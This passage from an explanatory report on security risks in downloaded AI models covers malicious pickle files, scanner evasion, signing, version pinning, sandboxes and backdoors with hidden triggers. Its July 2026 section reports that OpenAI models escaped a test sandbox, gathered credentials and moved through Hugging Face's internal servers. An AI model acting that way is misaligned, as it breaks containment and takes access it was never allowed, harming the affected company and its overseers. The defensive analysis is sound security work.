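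Other criminals have used the hub only for storage. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* describes Android malware that attackers kept in Hugging Face datasets. When one repository disappeared in late December 2025, another with the same underlying code soon replaced it. Hugging Face removed the datasets after the security company Bitdefender reported them.

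### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset. The company's software ran code from the dataset while processing it, much as the converter had once run code from a model. The intruder then collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal groups of servers. An AI agent system carried out the whole operation in many thousands of actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said on 21 July that the intruder was its models, which had escaped from a sandbox during testing.

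The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. On 16 July, the company was still checking whether the agents had also reached customers' data. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and found nothing wrong when it checked its own published software. An intruder able to alter those could have reached the hub's users without a fake account or an owner's approval. Hugging Face closed the two routes through which the dataset had run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

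## What Bonner recommends and how well it works

Bonner's advice to people who download models appears in three places, and he shares the credit for two of them.

- In the December 2022 ransomware post, Wickens and colleagues recommended loading downloaded models only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They asked publishers to consider safer file formats and model signing.
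- In February 2023, Bonner told The CyberWire that people should above all keep downloaded models off corporate machines and expensive cloud systems, which an attacker might use to mine cryptocurrency. He also advised scanning model files, watching in a sandbox what a model does when it loads, and designing models so that users can verify their integrity.
- The CanSecWest slides from 2024 end with a list of cryptographic signing, integrity checks and security evaluation, with no further explanation.

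HiddenLayer gives advice on provenance, the record of where a model came from, who made it and how it was altered. In a January 2023 post on supply-chain threats, the company tells readers to ask whether their training data comes from a trusted source, whether anyone could have tampered with a model, and whether they can verify the model's integrity. The last question overlaps with Bonner's request to suppliers, but he did not discuss tracing a model's history.

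### Scanning

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them. It finds the Python functions the file would import and checks them against a list of safe functions, a list of dangerous ones, or both. A clean result means only that the scanner detected nothing dangerous.

Bonner's team also tried to detect the programs they had hidden in a model's weights. They measured how random the last bits of the weights looked and how far the values strayed from normal. These measurements sometimes exposed a plain Python script, which has regular patterns, but often failed once they encrypted the program. They therefore advised looking for code that runs when a model loads, and published a free detection rule for malicious pickle files.

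They also tried Fickling, a free scanner from Trail of Bits. It produced three warnings about an unmodified PyTorch model, because PyTorch rebuilds weights with functions that Fickling treats as risky. Fickling caught several obvious malicious commands but missed one that used a less familiar part of Python's standard library. The team reported the gap before publishing.

Four years later, scanners still had both problems. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on 706 harmless pickle models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177, or 25.1 percent. Fickling flagged nearly all of those it could read. ModelScan raised few false alarms but could not read about 30 percent of the files. None of the three could scan a set of files that researchers had packaged to evade them.

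The 25 percent figure probably overstates PickleScan's usual rate of false alarms. The sample appears to combine 685 files with no valid scan result on Hugging Face and the 21 it had labelled "unsafe", so it contains an unusual number of difficult cases. Still, Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" labels as false alarms. Hugging Face had marked about a third of the files that did have a result (2,998 of 8,859) with "caution". Users who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it.

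Real attackers have also got two malicious models, known as nullifAI, past Hugging Face's scanner. ReversingLabs found them in 2025, and that December JFrog published further flaws in PickleScan.

Scanners can also mislead users when they don't support a file's format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their Keras and Skops exploits several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub gave two of the Skops files the overall label "Safe", because none of its scanners supported the format and one returned "No issue" for a file it had no rules to judge. The hub also marked harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a Lambda layer that did nothing. In the team's survey, 39 of 53 people said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners, so a mistaken "Safe" label could persuade someone to load a file they would otherwise have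 avoided.

Qin and colleagues built a better scanner, which follows pickle's instructions step by step without running the dangerous ones, and considers both the name of each function and how the file uses it. It detected all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. Because they designed both the scanner and the benchmark, these results don't show how the scanner would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

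Even an accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1 percent, in at least one project, and more than 5,000 code repositories that referred to a flagged model. They then looked for recurring patterns in Python code from 817 repositories and found none in which developers verified a model's provenance or removed dangerous content before loading it.

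This is the best independent evidence for Bonner's claim that people load models without checking them, though a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Some are flagged only for using a risky format. A company may also inspect a model before its developers write the code that loads it. But the evidence does show that publishing a warning on the hub does not stop people from using the model.

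### Safer formats

Publishers appear to have moved towards safer formats. Pickle was the most common format on Hugging Face in 2023. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 (9.3 percent) contained pickle models. The two findings cover different groups of models, so comparing them doesn't give the exact decline, but a newly published popular model is now unlikely to use pickle.

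Users can't avoid pickle just by choosing well-known publishers. The remaining pickle models included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. A safer format protects only the file that uses it, as Unit 42 showed with attacks through configuration files.

### Signing and provenance

In 2023 Bonner complained that models lacked basic ways to verify their integrity. HiddenLayer has since helped to build one. Wickens co-led the model-signing project at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the project's first full version in April 2025. That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) set out its signature format as a standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Their co-authors came from NVIDIA, and Maruseac works at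 Google. Bonner is not an author of either announcement.

To sign a model, the publisher's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, for each file. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher should have. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If anything differs, verification fails.

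The list can cover configuration files and tokenizers as well as weights. If publishers include those files, signing could expose the tokenizer tampering that HiddenLayer demonstrated in 2026. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly leave a model's templates and settings unsigned, so an attacker can change them. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack in that paper, but people rarely do this on open hubs.

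A valid signature shows where a model came from and that it has not been altered since it was signed, but not that it is harmless. A publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not, and an attacker who steals the publisher's key can sign anything. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives SolarWinds as an example of the danger from leaked keys. It recommends short-lived certificates, such as those from the signing service Sigstore, as an alternative to keys that people must protect for years.

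A 2024 attack on the software company Ultralytics showed that malicious software can carry genuine records of origin. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that the first malicious releases came through the project's own release system and had valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a release came from. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload more releases, which had no attestations. Investigators could use the missing attestations to tell the two batches apart, but a user who checked only for a valid attestation would have accepted the first batch.

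Establishing a model's provenance takes more than a signature on the finished file. A publisher can also sign a statement about how it made the model and which data it used. Users still have to decide whether to believe the publisher, but nobody else can alter the statement unnoticed. Models are often fine-tuned, compressed or converted to another format, and each step produces new files that the original signature does not cover. CoSAI therefore says that whoever changes a model must sign the result, so that users can trace it back through each version. This works only if everyone involved keeps and signs these records. In mid-2025 the OpenSSF format did not yet support detailed records of training data and hardware.

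Some publishers have adopted signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard. But a signature protects only people who check it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks in the coding patterns they studied in 2026. On the evidence so far, Bonner's complaint that signing tools did not exist is out of date, but his concern that users can't tell whether someone has altered a model still applies to many downloads.

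### Fixing the version

Developers can also protect themselves by specifying exactly which version of a model to download, though none of the three sources of Bonner's advice mentions this. A program that downloads a model by name alone usually gets the latest version, even if someone has just replaced the files. Version labels such as "v1.0.0" offer limited protection, because the repository's owner can move a label to different files. A commit hash, a long identifier that Hugging Face calculates from the contents of a version, always refers to the same files.

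For their undated study *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel started with the 50,000 most popular open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and two as safe. Their headline figure, that 99 percent of the repositories had the problem, includes the partly safe ones. The unsafe ones alone make up 97 percent.

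Both figures suggest that few developers fix versions, at least in popular public projects. Neither measures how often anyone has replaced a model, and the sample may not represent companies' private code. Hinds and Kammel used an automated tool to classify the code and have added a similar check to Bandit, a free program that checks Python code for security problems.

Pinning a model to one version by its hash would block the account-name attack that Unit 42 demonstrated, because someone who took over an old account name could not upload different files with the same hash. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious. When a publisher corrects a model, developers also have to review the new version and update the hash.

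### Sandboxes

Bonner told The CyberWire that a sandbox could reveal, for example, a model that opens a command prompt to let an attacker control the computer. Someone watching should see this if the code runs as soon as the model loads. A test in which nothing happens is weaker evidence. Testing the fake OpenAI release on Linux would have missed the theft, and a backdoor like ShadowLogic would pass unless the tester happened to show the model the picture that triggers it.

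A sandbox can still limit the damage from code that the test missed, but how much depends on what the user puts inside it. When Google recommended sandboxes for untrusted TensorFlow models, HiddenLayer warned that a model could still steal or corrupt training data there. Its 2023 supply-chain post had already shown a hijacked model on SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building models, stealing training data from cloud storage with badly configured access settings. HiddenLayer suggested restricting access and, in some cases, disconnecting models from the internet during training, but noted that an attacker's code could wait until the connection returned.

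Google's advice and HiddenLayer's warning are compatible. A sandbox with no internet connection and only dummy data would protect a user from most of what a malicious file could do, unless the file exploited a flaw in the sandbox. But a company that wants to fine-tune a model on its customers' records has to put those records where the model's software can read them. Bonner's rule about corporate machines has the same difficulty. It is sensible for someone trying out an unfamiliar model, but a company that decides to use the model will eventually have to run it where it could reach something valuable.

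The slides' third item, security evaluation, could include testing a model's answers as well as its files. Testing answers matters most for a backdoor trained into the weights, because there is no added code or altered graph to find. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to find such a backdoor if the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger that the testers don't know. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoors in LoRA models, which adapt a larger model with a small set of extra weights. CrowdStrike sells security products, and its method addresses only this kind of model.

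### Comparing the measures

The table compares how well five measures work against four kinds of attack. In the conversion-service case, a user downloads a model that the hijacked service has altered. A dagger (†) marks a judgement inferred from how the measure works because no test settles it directly.

| Measure | Code in a model file | Hijacked conversion service | Lookalike repository | Backdoor in learned behaviour |
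|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for code | Partial: finds known methods, with misses and false alarms | Weak: the altered file may contain no code† | Partial: only if it covers scripts too† | None: there is no code to find† |
| Safer formats | Strong for the weights file, weaker for files around it | None: altered weights can be in Safetensors | None if the malware is in a separate script | None: the format preserves the backdoor† |
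| Checking the original publisher's signature | Partial: detects later tampering, not a malicious publisher | Strong, unless the user accepts the service's signature instead† | Strong if the user requires the real publisher's signature† | Partial: detects only a backdoor added after signing† |
| Fixing the version | Partial: blocks later replacements† | Strong if the user chose a version from before the attack† | None: it fixes the wrong model in place† | Partial: blocks only later changes† |
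| Sandbox or separate machine | Strong, except for data and systems within reach | Weak: altered weights can still give wrong answers† | Strong if no passwords or valuable data are inside† | Weak: testers may never see the trigger† |

Someone downloading a model is probably best protected by combining a safer format, a fixed version from a publisher whose identity they have checked, and a sandbox without sensitive data. Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but a clean scan doesn't make the other precautions unnecessary. This ordering is also a judgement, since no study has compared all five measures in practice.

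### HiddenLayer's commercial interest

HiddenLayer benefits when companies worry about downloaded models. It was already advertising a model-scanning service in January 2023, and HiddenLayer (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had raised $100 million. In the podcast interview, Wickens brought up the company's scanner, saying it would be "silly" to miss the opportunity, but Bonner did not mention the scanner. Most of Bonner's advice requires no HiddenLayer product, and his team gave away a detection rule and recommended a free tool from another company.

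People with no stake in HiddenLayer's sales support several of Bonner's claims. Python's documentation confirms that pickle files can run code. Nguyen and colleagues found public projects using flagged models without visible checks, and academic tests confirm that users can't rely on scanners alone. Google and NVIDIA support signing, though both have their own reasons to promote the standard they helped write.

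Other claims depend more on security companies. The 2022 finding that encrypted programs in weights often escape detection comes from the team's brief account, which gives no detection rates. Companies that sell scanners, including JFrog and Protect AI, have supplied many of the counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face. There is also some academic evidence. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious models during three months of monitoring the hub, though this does not show how many people loaded them.
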